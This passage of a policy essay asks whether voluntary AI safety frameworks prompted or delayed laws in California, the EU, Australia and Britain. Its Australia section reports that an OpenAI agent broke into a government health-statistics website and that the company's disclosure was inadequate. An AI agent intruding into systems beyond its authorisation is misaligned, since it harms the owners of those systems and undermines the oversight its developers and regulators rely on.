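There is evidence from California that voluntary practice helped bring about legislation, rather than just preceding it. In the findings at the start of SB-53, the legislature noted that the main developers already published frameworks as an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Legislators used this practice as their model and gave its unevenness as a reason to make it compulsory. Anthropic's support for the bill may also have helped, since a company can more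 easily back a law that requires what it already does.

The voluntary frameworks may also have limited what legislators asked for. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB-1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and made them liable for some disasters. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest models without considering how people used them, so the veto is not evidence that voluntary commitments stopped the bill. But the law that passed stayed much closer to what the companies were already doing. By June 2026, even Amodei thought that transparency laws like it were no longer enough.

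Voluntary commitments had less influence on the European Union's law. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before any of these frameworks existed, and governments gave final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul commitments came out. The commitments therefore neither prompted the Act nor delayed its adoption. They could have influenced the code of practice that followed in July 2025, under which developers of the most powerful models write a safety framework. By then, the experts who drafted the code had a dozen company documents to learn from. The similarity between the code and those documents is consistent with the view that voluntary practice prepares the way for law, but a regulator might have asked for written risk policies anyway, as regulators do in many older industries.

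Standing groups deserve little credit for these laws. Individual companies wrote the first frameworks, and governments at the Seoul summit set the deadline that led more companies to adopt them. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on frameworks came later, and no one has traced its influence in any statute.

### Australia's response to an AI intrusion

On 23 September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website for health statistics in June. A parliamentary committee sent him early advice on AI regulation on 12 October. On 10 November his government announced compulsory rules for frontier developers and released the recommendations from a review of the intrusion.

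Frontier developers would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with new standards. Each duty reflects a recommendation in the committee's letter, according to Piper Alderman. The review recommended considering compulsory deadlines for reporting incidents, after the government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

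These documents are good evidence that the intrusion and the poor disclosure helped cause the announcement. They also suggest that a voluntary system can speed up legislation when it visibly fails. OpenAI had promised in 2023 to share information about risks with governments, and Australian officials now want a legal duty to do so.

The other dates establish only the order of events. The announcement came six weeks after the White House accord and one day after the Paris call, but the committee had given its advice almost a month before the Paris call. Nothing in the published reasoning suggests that either text hastened the rules, and neither prevented the announcement. Voluntary practice may still have shaped the content of the rules, because companies were already publishing frameworks and letting some outsiders test their models.

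Britain, by comparison, has relied on voluntary testing of new models. In September Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the government's testing institute before release, the first time this had happened with a major model, according to Fladgate. The decision increased pressure to give the institute legal powers. Voluntary testing may have delayed a law while companies cooperated, but there is no direct evidence that ministers would otherwise have legislated sooner.

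Australia's plans could still weaken before they become law, because the government has not published a bill yet. The committee wanted to restrict how regulators could use information that companies volunteered about incidents, which might encourage early reporting. The announcement did not mention this, though the government has accepted the review's recommendation to explore similar protections. Developers will probably press for these protections during the consultation, with good reason. If they also persuaded ministers to drop independent evaluation because the White House accord already provides for auditors, that would be much stronger evidence of delay than any American case so far.
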